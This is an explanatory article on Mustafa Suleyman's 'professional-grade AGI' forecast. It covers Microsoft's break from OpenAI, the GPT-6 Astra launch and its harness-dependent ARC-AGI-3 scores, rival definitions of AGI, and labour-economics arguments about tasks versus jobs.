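# Professional-grade AGI: what the goal means, what it would require and why it is disputed

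## What "professional-grade AGI" means and who is building it

Professional-grade AGI means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can do most of the tasks an ordinary professional does in a day. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, used the phrase in an interview with the *Financial Times* in February 2026. He also forecast that AI would automate most of the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has long pursued a similar goal, which it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). In September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Both companies sell AI to employers, so each has a commercial interest in how people understand the term.

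### The basic terms

AGI means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, but the field has no agreed exact definition. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) called it an "often ambiguous" term that companies such as OpenAI use for systems with human-level performance. Superintelligence means AI that goes far beyond human performance. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Suleyman placed AGI a step before superintelligence but added that people use the terms "fairly interchangeably".

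The underlying technology is a model, a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of text, images and code rather than from rules written by programmers. An agent is a model that works through many steps using tools such as a browser, files and code. If an office manager needs to update a customer list, a chatbot gives instructions, while an agent opens the list, changes the entries and checks the result. Developers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

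Much of the argument over Suleyman's forecast depends on the difference between a task and a job. A task is one piece of work with an outcome, such as drafting a contract clause, while a job is a person's whole role, including choosing among many tasks and being responsible for the result. An AI system could draft every clause a law firm needs while a lawyer still decides which contract the client should sign and is held responsible if the advice is bad.

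### The February 2026 interview

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and joined Microsoft in 2024. Roula Khalaf, the editor of the *Financial Times*, interviewed him on video. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the interview, *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), he complained of confusion over what AGI means and offered several milestones in place of the term.

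The earliest is "artificial capable intelligence", a term Suleyman had coined three years before in his book *The Coming Wave*. A system reaches it by passing what he calls a modern Turing test, in which it receives $100,000 and must turn it into a million dollars by inventing a product, building a business and marketing the product. He expected models to manage this during 2026. Next comes professional-grade AGI, which Stellar Moments paraphrases as a system that can do most of a regular professional's daily tasks. Suleyman placed organisational AGI after that, meaning teams of such systems that coordinate and can run large institutions. He expected those "in the next two or three years".

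Professional-grade AGI is a lower bar than the word AGI may suggest. A system is compared with an ordinary practitioner and can still qualify if it fails at some of the day's tasks. The same system must work across professions, since a separate program for each would not be general, but the definition does not require scientific discovery or physical work.

Suleyman's dates drew more attention than his definition. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports that he predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks" and said that AI would fully automate most tasks that involve sitting at a computer within 12 to 18 months. Counted from the interview, that period ends between February and August 2027. The article's headline went further than the quotation, giving 18 months "for all white-collar work to be automated" and omitting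 the word "tasks".

Suleyman thought his forecast had already come true in software engineering. He said most engineers now use AI for the vast majority of the code they produce, and spend their time reviewing, designing and debugging. These engineers still have jobs, which matters for interpreting the rest of the forecast.

Suleyman's argument for the timetable is based on growth in computing power. He said developers had increased the computation used to train a model about a trillionfold in 15 years, and he expected another thousandfold increase in the next three. In a later interview he called the relation between computation and benchmark scores "log-linear", which means that each tenfold increase in computation produces a roughly equal gain in score. A trillionfold increase is twelve tenfold increases, and a thousandfold increase would add three more. But this relation covers only benchmark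 scores. It doesn't show how many more tenfold increases a model would need before it could do an accountant's everyday work, and Suleyman offered no separate argument for that part.

He also told the *Financial Times* that creating a model would become like creating a podcast or writing a blog, so every institution could have an AI designed to its own requirements, which is close to what Microsoft wants to sell.

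### Microsoft's break for independence

Until late 2025, Microsoft could not pursue this goal on its own. It had backed OpenAI and built products on OpenAI's models, and Bloomberg reported that it had agreed not to pursue AGI itself as part of the partnership.

A new contract in October 2025 removed that restriction. According to Neowin's *Microsoft aims to reduce dependency on OpenAI*, Microsoft may develop its own frontier models (the most capable of their time) and eventually its own AGI, and it keeps a 27% stake in OpenAI and access to OpenAI's models and intellectual property through 2032. That access includes systems that come after AGI, subject to safety conditions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Moves Toward AI Self-Sufficiency Amid Evolving OpenAI Ties*. OpenAI gained more freedom to find other investors and infrastructure partners.

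Within weeks, Suleyman announced a Superintelligence team that he would lead. He called its aim "humanist superintelligence", which GeekWire explained as advanced AI that remains under human control. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the move as an attempt to catch up in the race to build AGI. But Suleyman wrote in the announcement, "We reject narratives about a race to AGI" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Three months later, however, he was giving dates for professional-grade AGI.

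Microsoft's business reason for independence is fear of becoming a replaceable supplier. In a message that came out during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he did not want Microsoft "to be Intel and have OpenAI be Microsoft". Intel made the chips inside personal computers, but Windows was the platform, and computer makers could eventually replace Intel's chips with others. Suleyman made the same point about the long term in *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, an interview on *Decoder*, a podcast from the technology site The Verge. He said Microsoft could not remain "structurally dependent on a third party" for what he expected to be the most valuable technology of all time.

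Microsoft's great advantage is its customers. By Suleyman's count, 493 of the 500 largest companies store and process most of their data on its systems, including the Azure cloud service, the Microsoft 365 office programs and Teams. An agent doing an accountant's daily work needs the accountant's spreadsheets and email, which Microsoft already holds. Microsoft has found it harder to sell AI to those customers. The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman 'freed up' for superintelligence push* reported in March 2026 that only 3% of Microsoft Office subscribers had access to the 365 version of Copilot, the company's AI assistant. The Copilot app had about 6 million daily users in February, compared with 440 million for ChatGPT.

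That month Nadella reorganised the work. Suleyman stopped running Copilot directly to concentrate on models, and said he would build "enterprise tuned lineages", meaning families of models that Microsoft adapts for business use. Microsoft also hired Ali Farhadi, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, as a corporate vice president under Suleyman, who reported to Nadella, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reported that by late August Farhadi was leading the Superintelligence team and describing the same plan to build frontier models in-house and tune them for particular industries.

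The team's first large results came in June 2026, when Microsoft released seven models at Build, its developer conference, including MAI-Thinking-1, its first flagship reasoning model. Suleyman told Decoder that the model roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, on coding benchmarks, but that Microsoft had not yet deployed it at scale. He said OpenAI still made the best models in the world, and that those models powered most of what Microsoft did. Building one of the great laboratories would take Microsoft "probably the next two or three years", he said. On that estimate, Microsoft's laboratory would not be ready by the date he forecast in February for professional-grade AGI, so if the technology does arrive on time, Microsoft will quite likely be selling another company's version.

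### Tasks or jobs

The *Decoder* episode, released on 8 June 2026 according to Metacast's *Microsoft AI chief thinks superintelligence is near, but won't take your job* (2026), also contains the fullest dispute over what Suleyman meant in February. The interviewer read back his *Financial Times* sentence about "white-collar work", which listed the lawyer, the accountant, the project manager and the marketing person and claimed that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. The interviewer thought this implied that people in those professions would have no jobs a year later, and asked whether that was still the timeline.

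Suleyman immediately objected, "I said tasks. So that does not mean jobs." He said labour economists have long divided roles into components, such as sending an email, talking to a colleague or putting together a PowerPoint. He predicted that AI would take over more of these tasks and that people would spend the time they saved on creative work and judgement.

The interviewer objected that the sentence did not distinguish tasks from sub-tasks and was about white-collar work in general. He said that if agents did most of what lawyers do, the practice of law would look totally different within a year, whether that work was called tasks or sub-tasks. Suleyman kept to his definition, answering that tasks are the work a person does "to get your overall job done".

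The wording supports Suleyman more than the interviewer. The February sentence does contain "tasks", as does his definition of professional-grade AGI, and his remarks about software engineers fit the reading he gave in June. The interviewer's inference that lawyers would have no jobs does not follow. But Suleyman's examples became much smaller over the four months. "Most, if not all professional tasks" must include writing the legal brief and preparing the accounts, and a machine that did those would change the professions far more than one that sent emails. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, took the June remarks as a retreat. They can also be read as a clarification that narrowed the claim.

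Suleyman went on to say that automation would reach "tasks, jobs, roles, activity", and that one could quibble over whether this would take a few years, a decade or twenty years. The interviewer suggested that political resistance to AI, including bans on data centres, had led the industry to soften its language. Suleyman replied that his beliefs had not changed in six months and pointed to the warnings in his book.

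In the same interview, Suleyman was asked a question that bears on how anyone would know the goal had been met. He had said that chatbots had reached human-level performance in conversation for quite a wide range of tasks, and the interviewer asked how he measured that. Suleyman cited the daily briefing that his own assistant compiles from his email, Teams conversations and documents, with a list of actions to take next, which he called "basically better than what my chief of staff can produce". He added that many millions of people turn to chatbots for advice and emotional support. The interviewer said he disagreed with almost all of this, and that summarising a task list well is a different ability from helping someone through a crisis. His objection is reasonable, and it also applies to the larger goal. One executive's briefing is weak evidence of ability in accountancy or law, and popularity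 does not measure quality. Suleyman's definition of professional-grade AGI also lacks a clear measure, because it does not specify whether "most" tasks means most by number or by hours, how good the work must be, or how much checking by a person is allowed.

### OpenAI and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and aimed it at office work. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a model for "the most demanding professional work" that fills in forms, updates customer records, organises calendars and produces documents, spreadsheets and presentations using a company's own templates. Astra operates ordinary software through the screen, as a person does, so developers don't need to build a special connection for every program an agent uses, as Franzen (2026) noted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. In OpenAI's demonstrations, it formatted a legal contract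 and filled out a draft tax return from a wage statement. Days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 for the same customers, advertising it for coding, "knowledge work" and long-running problems.

OpenAI's scores show a large advance but also much room for improvement. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps, Astra scored 41.4%, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's tasks are not a representative sample of a professional's work, so the score cannot be converted into a share of that work. It still casts doubt on any claim that the model could take over most office workflows unaided.

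At a press briefing for the launch, Brockman said that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and added that "it might be about this model". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, which drew on The Verge's report, also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

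Several outlets attributed this view to the company. Franzen, for example, wrote that OpenAI said the model likely marked the onset of AGI. The reports that quote Brockman at more length support a narrower reading. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described the view as his personal belief and reported that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to Android Authority, he did not declare AGI on OpenAI's behalf, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials. Only days before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term, as reported in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence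 with Astra model release*.

Declaring AGI would once have had legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, because their earlier agreement made AGI a contractual trigger. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was now declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer had that function and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that it had become a marketing term, which OpenAI could now use without consequence. This is harsh, but the incentives did change, because an executive can now say "we're there" without setting off a dispute with the company's largest partner.

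The most striking result in the launch was Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. OpenAI obtained that score by letting Astra keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard reported that Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test, which removes that memory after every move so that different companies' models compete on equal terms. The higher score may well be the fairer guide to what Astra can do in practice, since people at work remember what they tried a minute ago. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, still declined to treat the result as proof of AGI, because the test environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

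## Rival definitions of human-level AI

Whether a system counts as AGI depends on what the definition measures. OpenAI defines AGI by paid work, while several definitions from university researchers and Google DeepMind concern mental abilities such as memory and reasoning. Suleyman's professional-grade AGI is also about work, but he has given little detail, and the rival definitions help to show what he left out.

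Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that could work wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis.

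### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard divides this definition into breadth across different kinds of work and enough autonomy to do it without a person directing every action. The word "outperform" also excludes systems that only equal people. The Charter does not specify which people the system must outperform.

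*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that reviews nine definitions, identifies two problems with using economic value to define AGI. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. A system must also be in use before it produces value, so legal or social barriers could delay "AGI" even if the technology were ready. However, the Charter's wording doesn't strictly require use, because a trial could show that a system outperforms people before anyone employs it.

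OpenAI's contract with Microsoft needed a more exact definition, because Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the companies agreed that AGI must outperform people at most commercially valuable work and generate returns of about $100 billion for early investors. Profit is a poor sign of general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

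The profit threshold no longer appears to have any effect. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on the outcome. The following April, Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". None of the five terms it listed mentions AGI or the panel. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concluded that the clause no longer applied, "as far as I can tell". That seems right for the payments and the exclusivity, although an October 2025 provision about OpenAI's confidential research methods might still apply. The Charter's definition still stands, but OpenAI gave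 AGI less weight in the new principles it published in April 2026, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Suleyman's test for artificial capable intelligence also uses money as the measure, giving a system several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Morris and colleagues liked the test's focus on complex, many-step tasks in the real world, but they thought it narrower than the Charter's definition and warned that a system aiming only at profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

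A system could also pass the test by luck. A program that stakes the whole sum on a fair bet paying ten times the stake has a 10% chance of passing, so a developer who ran fifty copies could expect about five to pass. Suleyman rules out plain gambling by requiring the system to invent and market a product, but new products are also risky bets, so one success would prove little. The test is also harder than a milestone before professional-grade AGI should be. Few ordinary accountants or lawyers could multiply their capital tenfold in several months, so a system might well reach professional grade and still fail.

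### Definitions based on mental abilities

Legg's early definition describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and he now calls a system at that level "minimal AGI". Most people cannot draft a merger agreement, so a minimal AGI would not have to, but it would not qualify if it lacked a mental skill that nearly everyone has. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those that only exceptional scientists and artists show, so a system could meet Legg's definition long before it met Hassabis's.

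Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. They score a system on ten domains worth 10 points each, and it needs all 100 points to count as AGI. Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for example, gives 4 points for learning new associations, 3 for remembering stories and events, and 3 for exact recall.

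| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

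The total score can mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A system could score 90% while being unable to store new memories, like a person with amnesia. They also chose to weight each ability equally, so hearing counts as much as reasoning, which is defensible when describing the human mind but odd when describing an accountant's abilities. The score also leaves out specialised professional knowledge, so a system could reach 100% without knowing enough tax law to prepare a company's accounts.

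GPT-5's zero for memory storage depends on a disputed rule. Developers often compensate for a model's lack of lasting memory by letting it read a very large amount of text at once or by giving it a tool that searches documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and do not count them as memory. *A bad definition of AGI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Hendrycks and colleagues give no sound way to tell a workaround from a genuine ability. It adds that people might live with obvious AGIs for a hundred years while those systems still failed the test.

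The critique is reasonable, since a lawyer who relies on a notebook is still a lawyer. But Hendrycks and colleagues also make a testable claim, that the substitutes fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. OpenAI has since given Astra a substitute of this kind in Codex, its coding software, where the model can keep notes through a long session and search earlier parts of it. If Astra can use those notes to finish projects that last for weeks, employers will care little whether the notes count as memory.

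Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 would rate AI systems separately on ten faculties instead of giving them a single score. The faculties include attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking). Burnell and colleagues propose giving AI systems and a large sample of people the same private tests, then showing what share of the people each system beats on each faculty. They write that a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, but that anyone deploying it should still test it on the actual work. They also found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

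### DeepMind's levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with levels of performance, measured mainly against adults who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, while a "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. They rate breadth separately, as either narrow or general. They classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow, and the chatbots of 2023 as general but only Emerging.

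Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from ability because the owner of a system may choose to supervise it even when it could work alone. At the lowest level of their autonomy scale, a person does everything. At the next four levels, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, and at the highest it is an agent that works entirely by itself.

Competent AGI, the nearest published match for professional-grade AGI, requires performance at least equal to the median skilled adult's on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. Morris and colleagues thought that Suleyman's artificial capable intelligence fitted this level best, and they put the definition in OpenAI's Charter at Exceptional. By that classification, Microsoft's and OpenAI's goals are two levels apart, although they sound similar.

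The levels are also incomplete. Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks to establish generality or set the share a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised them for treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five degrees of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels, and that the choice of benchmarks and the certification of results remain tied to DeepMind. DeepMind could therefore end up judging its own product.

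### What "professional-grade" leaves open

A "regular professional" sounds like a median one, but the median depends on the comparison group. Morris and colleagues would compare an AI accountant with people who know accounting. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That sample suits tests of general ability, but it would set far too low a standard for accountancy, since most adults have never prepared a set of accounts. Clients may also want someone better than the median professional. For example, a patient with a rare disease needs a doctor who recognises it, and the average doctor may not.

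Suleyman did not specify how many occupations a system must cover. A system might do most of a marketing manager's tasks but few of a lawyer's, and the definition gives no way to combine the two results.

Even within one occupation, whether a system counts as human-level can depend on how tasks are weighted. Suppose an accountant works 160 hours in a month, with 80 tasks that take half an hour each and 20 that take six hours each. A system that does all the short tasks and none of the long ones has done 80% of the tasks but only 25% of the hours. Weighting by value could lower the figure further if clients pay mainly for the long tasks.

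Suleyman limited his forecast to work at a computer, but accountants also count stock in warehouses and lawyers appear in court. If the definition leaves those tasks out, AI could more easily do "most" of the day's work. The Charter's phrase "economically valuable work" seems to include nursing and plumbing, but Morris and colleagues noted that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021 and inferred that the company did not mean to include physical work.

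A system's reliability affects how much supervision it needs. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task. One system might always succeed at 60 tasks out of 100 and always fail at the rest, while another has a 60% chance of success at every task. Both average 60%, and Suleyman's definition doesn't distinguish between them, but an employer could leave the first system alone with its 60 tasks, while someone would have to check everything the second produced.

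Few of the definitions mention cost, although it would matter to any employer. Hendrycks and colleagues include it only in a separate category, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

### A worked example

The table applies the main definitions to a hypothetical system that matches or beats professionals on 85% of short deliverables, such as a memo or a spreadsheet. The system finishes only 25% of whole projects, and a person must review its work.

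| Definition | Does the system meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | No | It needs review, so it is not highly autonomous, and a tie is not outperforming |
| Suleyman's professional-grade AGI | Yes for short tasks, no for whole projects | The definition does not specify how to divide or weight the work |
| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | Possibly | Review does not count against it, but it must also learn new skills and do most other cognitive tasks |
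| Expert AGI, from Morris and colleagues | Not shown | Beating individual professionals does not establish the 90th percentile |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Not shown | Professional work does not reveal gaps in everyday mental skills |
| Hassabis's full range of cognition | No | People can finish the projects that it cannot |
| The score from Hendrycks and colleagues | Not shown | Work samples do not measure the ten domains |
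| Suleyman's $100,000 test | Not shown | Building a business is one long project, at which it might succeed or fail |

The system clearly fails OpenAI's definition, but Suleyman could reasonably call it a success. He already counts software engineering as a success even though engineers still review what AI writes, so he would not object to this system needing review. Someone who used the system to replace a project manager would decide after the first few projects that it had failed, though both people could be using the word "tasks" correctly.

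If graders compared the system with typical professionals, the 85% figure suggests roughly Competent performance on that type of deliverable. But it doesn't measure how bad the other 15% are, and it counts a tie the same as a clear win.

### How a test's rules change the verdict

Test conditions can matter as much as the definition of AGI, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark therefore measures how many actions an agent needs to work out and complete an unfamiliar game. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This probably made the baseline harder to beat, because it left out the people who got stuck.

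Astra's two scores came from different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, discarded Astra's hidden reasoning between requests but let it carry forward whatever notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the 99.9%, used OpenAI's own features to preserve that reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI describes these features in its launch notes as general settings that do not target the benchmark.

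Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that this was 34 points above Astra's best result in the Standard harness, achieved at maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 versus $26,098. By comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

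OpenAI had already reported the same effect with its previous model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Many news reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had done so. The comparison exaggerated the improvement between models, because part of the difference came from the harness.

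Astra matched people in the Provider Adapter by ARC Prize's measure of efficiency. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra did not do.

Burnell and colleagues favour testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that a better harness then makes the model inside it look more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The comparison fits another of ARC Prize's experiments, because Astra could run code and built its own maze solver, while the human testers had no such tools. It fits the Provider Adapter less well, because that harness mostly gave Astra access to its own earlier reasoning, and the human testers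 could remember theirs.

### Is AGI a useful idea?

Within days of Astra's release, commentators disagreed about whether it was AGI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI developers use, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", Business Today reported. The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang, with reservations, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*.

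Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) warned in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term AGI creates an illusion of consensus. The definitions they collected range from intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to" a human's to AI that beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. They want researchers to pursue more specific goals instead. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, computer scientist Joanna Bryson complains that the term made work on narrow problems look frivolous, although some of that work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field.

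The September argument supports the charge of false consensus, since Huang and Walsh plainly meant different things. But the charge is weaker against a definition with stated tests. People who dislike the weights that Hendrycks and colleagues chose can still work out whether a system has reached 100%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, raise a different objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that no threshold of ability would bring sudden economic change, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. Their argument could be true even if a system met every definition above. It is a reason to doubt that AGI would transform offices at once, but it doesn't make AGI meaningless.

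Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the word "general". He argues that human intelligence is specialised, so a machine that matched it would not be general either. Hassabis has answered that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to solve every possible problem. The dispute matters little for professional-grade AGI, which requires a machine to do what professionals do, whether or not that ability is called general.

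#### Marcus's ten tasks

After Astra's release, Marcus published a ten-point list and judged that Astra met only one or two of the points. Forrester traced the list to a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage set these tasks:

- follow the plot and characters of a new film, and know when to laugh
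- do much the same for a new novel
- write accurate short biographies and obituaries
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
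- convert mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

Forrester complained that several of these tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI, and their difficulty supports his complaint. Marcus and Brundage count four tasks that ordinary adults might do, two that need experts, and four at the limit of what the most capable people achieve. A system that matched ordinary adults and experts on everything would complete six, and Brundage would lose the bet. They also described eight successes as "strong evidence" of generality, but a system could be general without reaching eight. Marcus's September verdict therefore shows that Astra falls short of a very high standard. The legal briefs and the code are the tasks most relevant to professional-grade AGI.

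#### The case that AGI is already here

The opposing view is that AI already has general intelligence by the standards people apply to one another. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that chatbots had become general enough, because they could discuss many topics, carry out many tasks and learn from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if the answers are often wrong. But they agreed that people are generally intelligent even though nobody performs consistently across all tasks, which means that a definition requiring success at everything would exclude every human.

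Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks renewed the argument in a 2026 *Nature* essay whose title says the evidence for human-level intelligence "is clear". In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say the essay treats passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation, as evidence of AGI. They reply that machines have passed versions of the test by exploiting gullible judges, and that developers often train models for the benchmarks used to test them. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people succeeded with new photographs too, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason as humans do.

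In part of this reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's mathematical results as rapid recombination of known techniques, sometimes on problems that had remained open only because they were obscure. That argument is less convincing now that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem that had been open for decades.

Their best evidence is an experiment on judgement in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld a firm verdict, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the uncertainty was stated in the material. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models use different processes, a difference that a definition based only on capability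 could miss. But misplaced confidence is also a fault in the work itself. A system could have general intelligence in the ordinary sense, as Chen and colleagues believe, and still give a client firm advice where a competent accountant would ask for more documents.

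## Why doing the tasks is not the same as doing the job

Suleyman told Decoder in June 2026 that he had meant tasks rather than jobs, a distinction labour economists have used for more than twenty years. Their models show how AI could do most of a professional's tasks without taking over the job, and under what conditions the job would disappear anyway.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published the best-known version of the task model in 2003 to explain how computers had changed American work. They treated a job as a set of tasks and asked which tasks a computer could do. At the time, programmers had to write down every rule a computer followed, so computers took over routine tasks such as calculating wages. Computers could not take over tasks whose rules nobody could state, such as persuading a client, but they made the people who did those tasks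 more productive. A lawyer with a searchable database, for example, can prepare an argument faster.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo extended the model in 2018 by letting the bundle of tasks change. In their version, machines take over existing tasks while new tasks appear that people do better, and the demand for labour depends on which happens faster. Checking an AI system's drafts is a new task of this kind.

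Language models have weakened the assumptions behind both versions. Because they learn from examples, they can write a persuasive letter without anyone having programmed the rules of persuasion, so the old list of tasks that were safe from computers is out of date. New tasks protect workers only while people are better at them, and an AI system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would take those over too.

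Economists often apply the task model through O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. They estimate the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up and call it the job's "exposure". In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took, and estimated that about 19% of US workers might see half or more of their tasks affected. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas complains that when people hear a job is 80% exposed, they picture 80% of it disappearing. He also objects to adding up tasks one by one, because this assumes that automating one task has no effect on the others.

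### How the remaining work limits output

Suppose that AI instantly does work that used to take 80% of the hours in a job, and a person must still do the rest. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 20, so output can rise at most fivefold, however fast the AI becomes. In general, if AI takes over a share *s* of the hours, output can reach at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. Computer engineers call the same limit Amdahl's law.

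The limit is much lower if someone has to check the AI's work. In the last column of this table, checking takes a quarter of the time the person would have needed to do the work.

| Share of hours AI takes over | Maximum output, no checking | Maximum output, with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.5 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 3.5 times |
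| 100% | No limit from the person's time | 4 times |

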